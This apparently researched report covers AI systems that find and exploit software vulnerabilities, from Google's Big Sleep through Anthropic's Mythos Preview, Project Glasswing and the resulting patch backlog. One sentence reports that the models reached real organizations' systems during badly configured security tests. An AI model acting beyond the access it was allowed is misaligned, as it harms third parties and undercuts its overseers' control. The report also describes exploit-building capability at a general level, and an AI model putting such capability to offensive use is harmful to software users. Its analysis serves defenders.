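SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The query asks for a row by its built-in identifier. SQLite numbers this table's ordinary columns 0 to 3 and the row identifier −1. The faulty routine subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in a list. For the row identifier it gets −2, so it writes to memory two places before the list begins. In a normal release this would corrupt a stored memory address that the program uses moments later, and an attacker could probably exploit that.

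SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report. No official release contained it yet, so users were never exposed.

### Why fuzzing missed it

OSS-Fuzz had been testing SQLite, but its harness left out the number-series table. Another harness contained an older copy of the routine that didn't have the bug. The researchers then ran the fuzzer AFL on the same program Big Sleep had tested, with starting inputs that included the necessary keywords. AFL had not found the bug after 150 hours of processor time.

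Code coverage was a poor guide here, probably because a condition on the row identifier runs mostly the same code as a condition on any other column. AFL also struggles with strict formats such as database queries, while the model could write valid queries from the start and had a reason to try particular ones.

The Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer designed specifically for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective as the language model.

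Fuzzers also remain more accurate, because they report only inputs that have already made a program fail, while a model can describe a convincing flaw that does not exist. In July 2026 Kilian and Ingram still warned that purely agent-based scanners often produce many false positives, and that continuously scanning large projects with the best models costs more than most projects can afford.

### The attack that Big Sleep is said to have stopped

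On 15 July 2025, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced in *A summer of security* (2025) that Big Sleep had found an SQLite flaw known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild. It remains the clearest claim that an AI defender acted before real attackers could.

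The flaw itself is public as CVE-2025-6965. A query with more terms of a certain kind than SQLite had allowed for could corrupt memory. SQLite fixed it in version 3.50.2 in late June, about two weeks before the announcement.

In *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson told The Record that the company's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers "staging a zero day" but could not tell which flaw they meant to use. The group passed these limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. As in 2024, people told the agent roughly where to look, and this time they also detected the threat.

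Google would not name the attackers, describe the clues, or give SecurityWeek technical details. In *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, SecurityWeek points out that nobody outside Google knows what information Big Sleep received or how Google judged that an attack was coming. The public cannot check whether the attackers had a working exploit, whether they had already used it, or whether Big Sleep found the same flaw as the attackers. If the clues pointed only to SQLite in general, the agent could have found a different flaw in it.

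SecurityWeek knew of no reports of attackers exploiting any SQLite flaw, and the US government's incomplete list of exploited vulnerabilities contained none. This would fit with Google having stopped the attack in time, but also with no attack through SQLite having been on the way. According to the SQLite advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2025), an attacker needed to be able to insert their own database commands into an application. Many applications do not allow that, so the flaw would have been awkward to use.

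Google has a large threat intelligence operation and made a specific statement, so it is reasonable to believe that attackers were preparing something. However, Google is the only source for the claim that their flaw was the one Big Sleep found. Even if the claim is true, the attackers found the flaw first, and Google's achievement was getting a patch released before they used it. Google hasn't published how long the search took, so the case provides little evidence about speed. As with libwebp, products with their own copies of SQLite needed separate updates.

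### XBOW and the bug-bounty programs

XBOW, an agent from a startup of the same name, tests live websites without access to their source code. The company entered it on HackerOne, a platform where organizations invite strangers to report flaws, often for a reward called a bug bounty. In mid-2025 XBOW became the first automated tester to lead HackerOne's US ranking.

This case has an unusually good check on accuracy, because the organizations that received the reports decided whether they were worth acting on. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* puts the total at nearly 1,060 submissions and gives outcomes for almost all of them:

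| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted, but mostly not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative", usually meaning that no action was needed | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| Still waiting for a decision | 158 |

Of the 886 reports with a decision, the organizations accepted 49 percent. Including duplicates, which describe real flaws that someone else had already reported, raises the share to 72 percent. Some of the reports marked "informative" were also technically correct, since certain programs exclude whole classes of flaw or flaws in other companies' software. XBOW's own figures contradict its claim that the organizations confirmed every submission as a real, actionable security issue.

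XBOW kept its error rate down with separate checks on each finding, which it calls validators. For example, to confirm a common flaw that lets an attacker run a script in other visitors' browsers, a validator opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the script runs. Some validators used a language model, but Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, argues for ordinary programs. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes him on the "good reasons not to trust language models" when they report a vulnerability.

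People did a fair amount of work around XBOW, which the company describes as needing no human input. They helped turn the bug bounty programs' written rules into a list of permitted targets, and XBOW's security team reviewed every report before sending it because of HackerOne's policy on automated tools. One program removed XBOW under its ban on automatic scanners.

Over 90 days, the organizations rated 54 of the flaws critical and 242 high. One previously unknown flaw, in remote-access software from Palo Alto Networks, affected more than 2,000 machines. But most of the 303 accepted reports went to organizations that acknowledged the problem without resolving it, so XBOW's ranking is a poor measure of how much it improved security.

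### CodeMender and Aardvark

Two systems that appeared in October 2025 also wrote patches. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) presented an agent that Google DeepMind had been building for six months. In that time, 72 of the agent's security fixes had gone into open-source projects, the largest of which had 4.5 million lines of code.

CodeMender uses a debugger and a code search to look for the root cause of a bug, then tests its patch by fuzzing and comparing the program's behavior before and after. A second model looks for differences that might break something. In one case, the crash report showed an overflow, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements in an XML file.

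Researchers at Google reviewed every patch before submitting it, and the maintainers then decided whether to accept it. That makes the 72 fixes better evidence than patches that have only passed a company's own tests. Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches the reviewers discarded or the maintainers rejected, so the error rate is unknown. CodeMender averaged a modest pace of just under three fixes a week, partly because Google was still developing it and presumably partly because of the reviews.

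CodeMender can also protect code with no known flaws. Google had it add notes on buffer lengths to parts of libwebp, the image library that attackers exploited in 2023. The compiler uses these notes to add a check before the program reads or writes each buffer. Popa and Flynn say that this would have made the 2023 flaw impossible to exploit, along with most other overflows in the annotated code. Unlike the machines of 2016, which added general protections to binaries, CodeMender can change the source code and correct its own errors when the result doesn't compile.

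On 30 October, OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent that uses the language model GPT-5 to look for software vulnerabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils Aardvark, an autonomous GPT-5 agent built to hunt software vulnerabilities* (2025). Aardvark first reads all of a project's code and writes a threat model, which describes what the project has to protect and how someone might attack it. It then monitors the project continuously and checks each new change against the threat model. If it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger it in an isolated copy and attaches a patch for a person to review. It does not use fuzzing.

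OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that Aardvark found 92 percent of the known and artificially inserted flaws in a set of test projects. This figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a tool that flagged every line would score 100 percent. By the time of the report, Aardvark had also found ten flaws in real open-source projects that were given CVE numbers.

In March 2026 OpenAI renamed the system Codex Security. OpenAI said that during the trial false positives had fallen by more than half and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90 percent. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how common false alarms still were. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* reported that over 30 days the tool scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. That is about one serious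 finding per hundred changes. The tool's open-source work had by then produced 14 CVEs, The Decoder reported.

### More than 500 flaws from Claude Opus 4.6

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and announced that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues gave it a virtual machine with the latest code, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions for using the tools and no custom software for finding flaws. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had needed months to build theirs.

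The model could also switch methods when one failed. In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, it tried fuzzing and then read the code, but found nothing significant. It then searched the project's history, found an old security fix, and looked for other places that used the same function without the fix. It found one and wrote a file that crashed the program. In 2024, Big Sleep had also looked for bugs related to earlier code changes, but people had chosen that strategy and supplied the changes.

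Another flaw, in the image library CGIF, is one that a fuzzer can miss even after running every line of the code. CGIF was written on the assumption that compressed data would never be larger than the original. GIF compression builds a table of patterns that have already appeared and, when the table fills up, adds a code to the output to clear it. An image that keeps filling the table can therefore compress to more data than the original and overflow the buffer. Triggering the overflow takes a very specific sequence of operations, which the model derived from how the compression method works.

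To avoid sending maintainers false reports, Anthropic concentrated on memory corruption, where a crash or a sanitizer can confirm most findings. Claude then removed duplicate crashes and ranked the rest. Anthropic's researchers checked each of the first findings and wrote the patches by hand, and later brought in outside researchers to help. The 500 includes only findings that passed this process. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many candidates human reviewers rejected, so the false-positive rate cannot be calculated from this figure.

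Outsiders disagreed about how significant the figure of 500 was. Willison (2026) quotes Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, who found the claim believable because the work consists of searching for known patterns with tools that quickly show whether a guess is right. Guy Azari, a former Microsoft security researcher, objected that maintainers had fixed only two or three of the 500 and that none had a CVE number, according to Slashdot's *AI Can Find Hundreds of Software Bugs* (2026). Anthropic had by then named three flaws as patched, so Azari may have been counting only the public ones. But later in February, Anthropic wrote that it was still working through triage and disclosure.

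Maintainers had reason to be wary of AI-assisted bug reports. In 2025, the curl project merged about 50 fixes based on one researcher's AI-assisted findings, according to Slashdot, but it later closed its bug bounty because of a flood of poor reports from people and AI tools.

### Firefox and Linux

A test on Firefox gives a better idea of Opus 4.6's accuracy, because Mozilla, which develops the browser, judged the results. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that the model reported its first flaw after 20 minutes. By the time three Anthropic researchers had checked and submitted that flaw, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

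Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all its findings without checking each one first. Over two weeks the model went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla counted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025. The other 90 may also have been real bugs, since a crash can be a bug without being a security risk. Firefox 148 fixed most of the reported problems, and Mozilla's developers wrote the vulnerability patches themselves.

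Opus 4.6 was much worse at attacking. Anthropic asked it several hundred times to turn the Firefox flaws into working exploits, at a cost of about $4,000, and it succeeded with two. Both exploits worked only in a test version without some of the browser's protections. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage for now but doubted it would last. Just over three weeks later, Calif used Claude to build its FreeBSD exploit in an afternoon, though the target was much less protected.

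Carlini also used the model to search the Linux kernel, with a short script that gave it one source file at a time and asked for the most serious vulnerability. One of the bugs it found dated from 2003. When two computers compete for the same file lock, the server writes a refusal of up to 1,056 bytes into a 112-byte buffer. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* traced five flaws that Carlini had reported or fixed. He hadn't sent several hundred more crashes to the maintainers because he had no time to check them.

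### Compared with the models of late 2026

Models improved quickly within this period. When Carlini repeated the Linux search with Anthropic models released six and eight months earlier, they found only a small fraction of the same flaws.

By late 2026 all of these systems were well behind newer ones such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Cloudflare tried Mythos Preview on 50 of its own code repositories and found that older models had spotted many of the same bugs. According to CyberScoop, the older models often could not work out how to exploit a bug or show that it was real, while Mythos Preview could combine several flaws into one attack and write its own proof. Much of the improvement was therefore in the last step of the loop, which had taken people so much time.

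By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, a true-positive rate of 94 percent. The confirmed total was about 12 times the figure announced in February. The 94 percent rate is not directly comparable with XBOW's 72 percent, because it includes real bugs that a maintainer may decline to fix, and XBOW's clients probably labeled many such bugs informative. Anthropic still described human review as the "rate limiting step".

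## Discovery at scale in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it would not release to the public. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Through a program also called Project Glasswing, the company offered the model to organizations that maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had tools as capable.

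Anthropic gave three examples of flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic says the model found nearly all the vulnerabilities, and developed many of the exploits, without human guidance.

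### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits than its ability to discover vulnerabilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that the model could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete attack. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on Firefox. Anthropic also had no safeguards that could reliably block attackers while letting defenders work, because both make much the same requests.

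Withholding one model would not stop other companies from building similar ones. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalizing a comparable model, which it would give to a small set of companies through the Trusted Access for Cyber program. Anthropic therefore planned to give defenders a head start.

Eleven organizations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source organizations.

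### What the head start depends on

A head start protects a system from a flaw only if someone finds the flaw, patches it and installs the patch before attackers have a comparable model. If these steps take *f*, *r* and *d* days, and the head start lasts *H* days, then *f* + *r* + *d* must be less than *H*. Suppose the head start is 90 days, developers need 14 days to release a patch, and owners take 30 days to install it. Only flaws found in the first 45 days or so are fixed in time. Finding twice as many flaws per day doesn't extend that period, and may shorten it if developers fall behind on patches.

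The plan also assumes that only the chosen partners can access the model. By the end of April, there were reports that someone had gained unauthorized access through an outside vendor. SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained how the controls failed.

Another assumption is that attackers would find largely the same flaws as defenders. If defenders remove 90 serious flaws from a program that contains 100, an attacker with the same model has only ten left to find, but if the program contains 10,000, removing 90 makes almost no difference. Finally, the partners' software has to include most of what people depend on, since everyone outside Project Glasswing gets no head start on fixing their own code.

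### The first month

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing*. Together, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

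Experience with false alarms varied. Cloudflare's team thought the model did better than human testers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used Mythos Preview alongside Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and saw a false-positive rate of about 30 percent, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell as the company adapted the models to its own systems.

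The partners counted their own findings and published few details, so outsiders cannot check the 10,000. Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives a better idea of the model's accuracy. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its candidate findings there as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (91 percent) were real, but only 1,094 were high or critical in severity. The model overrated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws. If partners relied on the model's ratings, their total may be too high for the same reason.

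In October, Anthropic said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. The partner figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate is doubtful, because partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer.

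### How Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in a month

Mozilla published its numbers, its methods and a sample of its bug reports, which makes Firefox the best-documented case. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. Firefox 148 had fixed 22 found by Opus 4.6.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code, but too many of their reports were wrong. After receiving Anthropic's findings in February, its engineers built a system on top of their fuzzing infrastructure that let a model write and run its own tests. They essentially told the model that a certain part of the code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test that triggered it. Developers received only the suspected bugs that a test had reproduced.

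The engineers began with Opus 4.6, watching it work and adjusting the instructions. They then ran many copies at once on temporary virtual machines, each searching one file. They also had to connect the search to Mozilla's process for removing duplicates, judging severity, assigning bugs and shipping fixes. Once this worked, they could simply replace Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview.

The jump from 22 to 271 therefore reflects Mozilla's improved methods as well as a better model. Mozilla credits both, and its system had already found many unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6.

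Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high-severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Some bugs in its published sample had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. Firefox runs the part that displays web pages in a sandbox, which keeps it away from the rest of the computer. Several bugs in the sample would let an attacker who already controlled that part break out of the sandbox, and fuzzers rarely find such bugs. Mozilla doesn't require a working exploit to rate a bug as high-severity, because it assumes that most memory errors are exploitable and saves its time for finding and fixing more. An attacker would usually need to combine several of these bugs to take over a computer.

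Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found roughly 308 of them, counting those fixed in other versions. People still had to write and review the patches. More than 100 contributed code, and others handled triage, testing and releases. Most open-source projects have far fewer people, and fixes for the flaws Anthropic reported to such projects came much more slowly.

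Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering shared templates that the browser's more privileged code relied on. Mozilla responded by making those templates unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. Mozilla's logs later recorded Mythos Preview trying this route many times and failing. The design change had blocked attacks that nobody had yet thought of, without Mozilla having to find each flaw.

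Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the defects "finite", according to TNW's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. He also wrote that defenders could now "win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Mozilla's engineers said they had not yet found all the hidden bugs. Mozilla will run out of bugs to find only if it removes flaws faster than new code adds them, so it plans to have models check each change as developers make it.

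### Whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a widely read security expert who lectures at Harvard, called the total "an extraordinary number". By June he was more critical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities was "just not true". He also objected that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain in detail.

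Many skeptics relied on tests by AISLE, a company that sells a competing system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the code behind some of Anthropic's best-known examples. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, found the FreeBSD overflow that Carlini had reported in March. The OpenBSD flaw, which requires careful reasoning about very large numbers, was much harder. At a reader's suggestion, Fort also showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code to see whether they would recognize it as safe.

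| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognized the repaired code | Found the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | No |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Partly |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Partly |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No |

Fort had already picked out the faulty function and explained where its data came from. Mythos Preview had to find the faulty function among many harmless ones, a task in which false alarms matter far more. The six models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. At that rate, a search of 1,000 safe functions would produce about 670 false reports. The real rate would probably be lower, since most safe code looks less suspicious than a newly repaired function. Fort responds that a good system around the model can narrow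 the search and filter out mistakes, and that this system matters more than the model.

Others reproduced some of the findings with larger public models. The security company Vidoc found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs with Opus 4.6 but never with GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), a critic's review, describes a run with two cheaper Claude models that produced eight findings in two minutes for 75 cents. Two of the eight matched Anthropic's examples. These tests may overstate the older models' ability, because a flaw is easier to find once it is known to exist.

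Curl was a fairer test because people and AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there, along with four false positives. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that it was more advanced than earlier tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would have. But in a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, AISLE replied that it had found six more confirmed vulnerabilities in curl after the Mythos scan, which Mythos Preview missed if they were already in the code it scanned.

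AISLE had also been reporting flaws since mid-2025, including all 12 fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Finding serious flaws in well-tested software clearly did not require access to Mythos Preview, which was restricted.

### Stronger evidence on attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

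The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had gained access.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI was much less certain how much discovery had improved. Partners found far more flaws, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search. The clearest gains were fewer false positives and better judgment about which flaws mattered. The ability to write exploits probably explains part of this, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

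Anthropic agrees with the skeptics more than the debate suggests. In its May update, it acknowledged that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they could not exploit them as effectively as Mythos Preview. In response to complaints about secrecy, it said that publishing unpatched flaws would endanger users. In April it had published cryptographic hashes of many findings. These short codes, each computed from a document, let anyone check later that the document existed at the time and hasn't changed.

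Schneier's flat denial goes further than the evidence, because nobody has published a test that gives Mythos Preview and its rivals the same large codebase and the same budget. But the skeptics are right that the Glasswing totals don't establish a large lead in discovery. Money, good tools and access to the developers may explain much of the result. Attackers could therefore have begun similar searches with public models before April.

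### How long the lead lasted

Mythos Preview's lead in discovery was small from the start, while its lead in carrying out attacks was larger but short-lived. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had reached six of ten and had also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. Palo Alto Networks was using GPT-5.5-Cyber by mid-May, about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

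If attackers had obtained a comparable model at that point, a patch that took 14 days to release and 30 to install would have come too late even for a flaw found on the first day.

Epoch AI's estimate suggests that other models needed longer to match the full version of Mythos Preview. They would have caught up around November if they had only kept to the earlier trend, but progress was probably faster. Epoch AI lists a 29 percent success rate for Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, had completed 34 of 50 tasks on the same benchmark, or 68 percent. The two test runs may have differed, but the large gap suggests that within six months a model outside the restricted Mythos line had overtaken the one Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release.

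### From restricted access to safeguards

Anthropic widened access in stages. In June it added about 150 organizations in 15 countries, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that the company lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release of such capabilities and knew of no other developer that had them. On 9 June, however, Anthropic released two new models. According to the independent site mythos.one, the public version, Fable 5, passed high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards removed. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks.

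From 21 August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code but could not give it instructions, which made it harder to ask for an exploit. They received a list of flaws with suggested patches, which a person had to approve, as TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains. Anthropic had reason to be careful because, as it disclosed in July, its models had reached real organizations' systems during badly configured security tests. It also set up a $35 million fund of model credits for open-source security, though TNW points out that credits help only projects that already have people to use them.

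In October Anthropic replaced the single restricted program with three levels of access for vetted security professionals, covering Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and other models. Glasswing members moved to the level with the fewest safeguards. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5, the safeguards stopped all 50 attack tasks for ordinary users, 46 for people approved only for defensive work, and none for people approved to test systems by attacking them. Defenders' head start now depended on the vetting and the safeguards, because the capability was no longer confined to a small group.

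OpenAI followed the same approach, with vetted access for security teams and an initiative called Daybreak, which Epoch AI counts as further investment in finding flaws. Google was a Glasswing partner and also a competitor, with its own agents, Big Sleep and CodeMender.

### The number of CVEs in 2026

The public catalogue of vulnerabilities also grew quickly. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major organizations and found 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, roughly 0.5 percent of the total. That implies about 88,000 CVEs by 9 November, or between 80,000 and 98,000 allowing for rounding. At the same pace, the full-year total would be a little over 100,000. Schneier's *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026)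 quotes a similar estimate from social media.

CVEs are a poor measure of the work done by Anthropic and its partners. Anthropic's share of them looks tiny next to the 129,000 vulnerabilities that it says its partners verified. Mozilla grouped most of its internally discovered Firefox 150 bugs, 316 in all, into three entries. Flaws that companies find in their own private systems usually get no entry. This probably applies to most of the 18,000 internal security issues that Anthropic said it had fixed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Many other findings remained secret while developers worked on patches. The CVE total therefore cannot show how much of the year's increase came from AI.

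## Why repairs fell behind discoveries in 2026

CVE totals show how many flaws people have catalogued, but not how many still need a patch. The best public record of repair is a dashboard that Anthropic opened in May 2026 to track the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, and maintainers had patched 629 of them. Searching for flaws had come to depend mainly on computing power, while nearly every later step still required human work.

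### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude finds, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms review some candidates and report the real flaws to maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this review, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. By November, 63 percent of all reports had gone out without outside review.

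The table compares the totals on two dates, 164 days apart. The May figures for reviewed and confirmed findings come from SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
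| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Reports had gone to 281 projects by May and 680 by November. Over the same period, the number of reported flaws with no known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458, or by about 18 a day. Even with no new reports, the projects would need almost four years to clear this backlog at the rate they had been patching. To keep it from growing, they would have had to patch flaws between six and seven times as fast.

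The candidate rate is less informative than it looks because Anthropic decides how much software to scan and when. VulnCheck recorded 26,153 candidates on 8 September, so almost four-fifths of the increase since May came in the last eight weeks. Patching was much steadier, at three or four patches a day both before and after early September, based on the 421 patches that VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) found on the dashboard at that time in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

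The patch and report totals are both probably too low. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to find the patch. In the autumn, Anthropic discovered that many of its reports duplicated others it had sent, and it stopped counting the duplicates. VulnCheck puts their number at roughly 1,660. If maintainers received all of these since May, they were getting about 31 reports a day rather than 21.

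The backlog may also be less dangerous than its size suggests, since maintainers tend to fix the worst flaws first. By Anthropic's estimate in May, they had patched 75 of 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity (14 percent). That leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 flaws (2 percent). Attackers have so far used very few of the flaws Anthropic's models found. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

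### The work at each stage

A security firm reproduces and triages each candidate it receives, then writes a detailed report for the maintainer. Together, the six firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day, or four to five each. By November, roughly 28,000 candidates had reached neither a firm nor a maintainer. At 27 a day, the firms would need nearly three more years to review them.

Many findings wait again after the firms confirm them. Of the 6,009 confirmed, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through this route. Some of the rest turned out to be known bugs, and Anthropic says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report many of the others. Anthropic also adjusts its pace to the number of reports a project already has. In May, several maintainers told the company they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down. The rate of 21 reports a day therefore partly reflects how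 many the maintainers could handle.

The clearest account of what a maintainer does with a report comes from curl, a data-transfer program whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the work in detail. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a security team of seven that was then receiving three or four reports a week. Someone usually replied within an hour. Several members then spent hours to days testing the claim and questioning the reporter. If the flaw was real, they agreed on a severity with the reporter, worked out a first patch, and wrote a public advisory, which required finding out which versions contained the flaw.

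Outside reviewers cannot do all of this for the maintainers, who know things an outsider can easily miss, such as whether anyone uses a feature in the way an attack requires. Claude and the security firms gave the same severity rating to 88 percent of the findings both had assessed. But when Garrity compared Claude's ratings with those of maintainers in September, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Maintainers rate only some of the flaws, so the true gap may be different.

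### VulnCheck's count of 217

On 9 November VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment. It reported that only 217 of the 37,966 findings had a fix, and that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September while adding nearly 12,000 findings. This looked like "a staggering failure" to Garrity. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities matter, so it has a commercial interest in showing that raw totals mislead, but anyone can check most of its figures against Anthropic's.

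The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of cryptographic hashes for findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic names the affected project there only after the flaw's disclosure period ends. Garrity could name the projects behind the 202 fixes listed in September, so Anthropic probably marks a flaw as fixed in the ledger only once its details are public. The dashboard's 629 also includes patches for flaws that are still secret. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and most CVEs come with a fix, which suggests that 217 is too low.

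Dividing either number by 37,966 makes repair look slower than it was, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. They had received 5,087 reports and patched 12 percent of those, twice the share in May.

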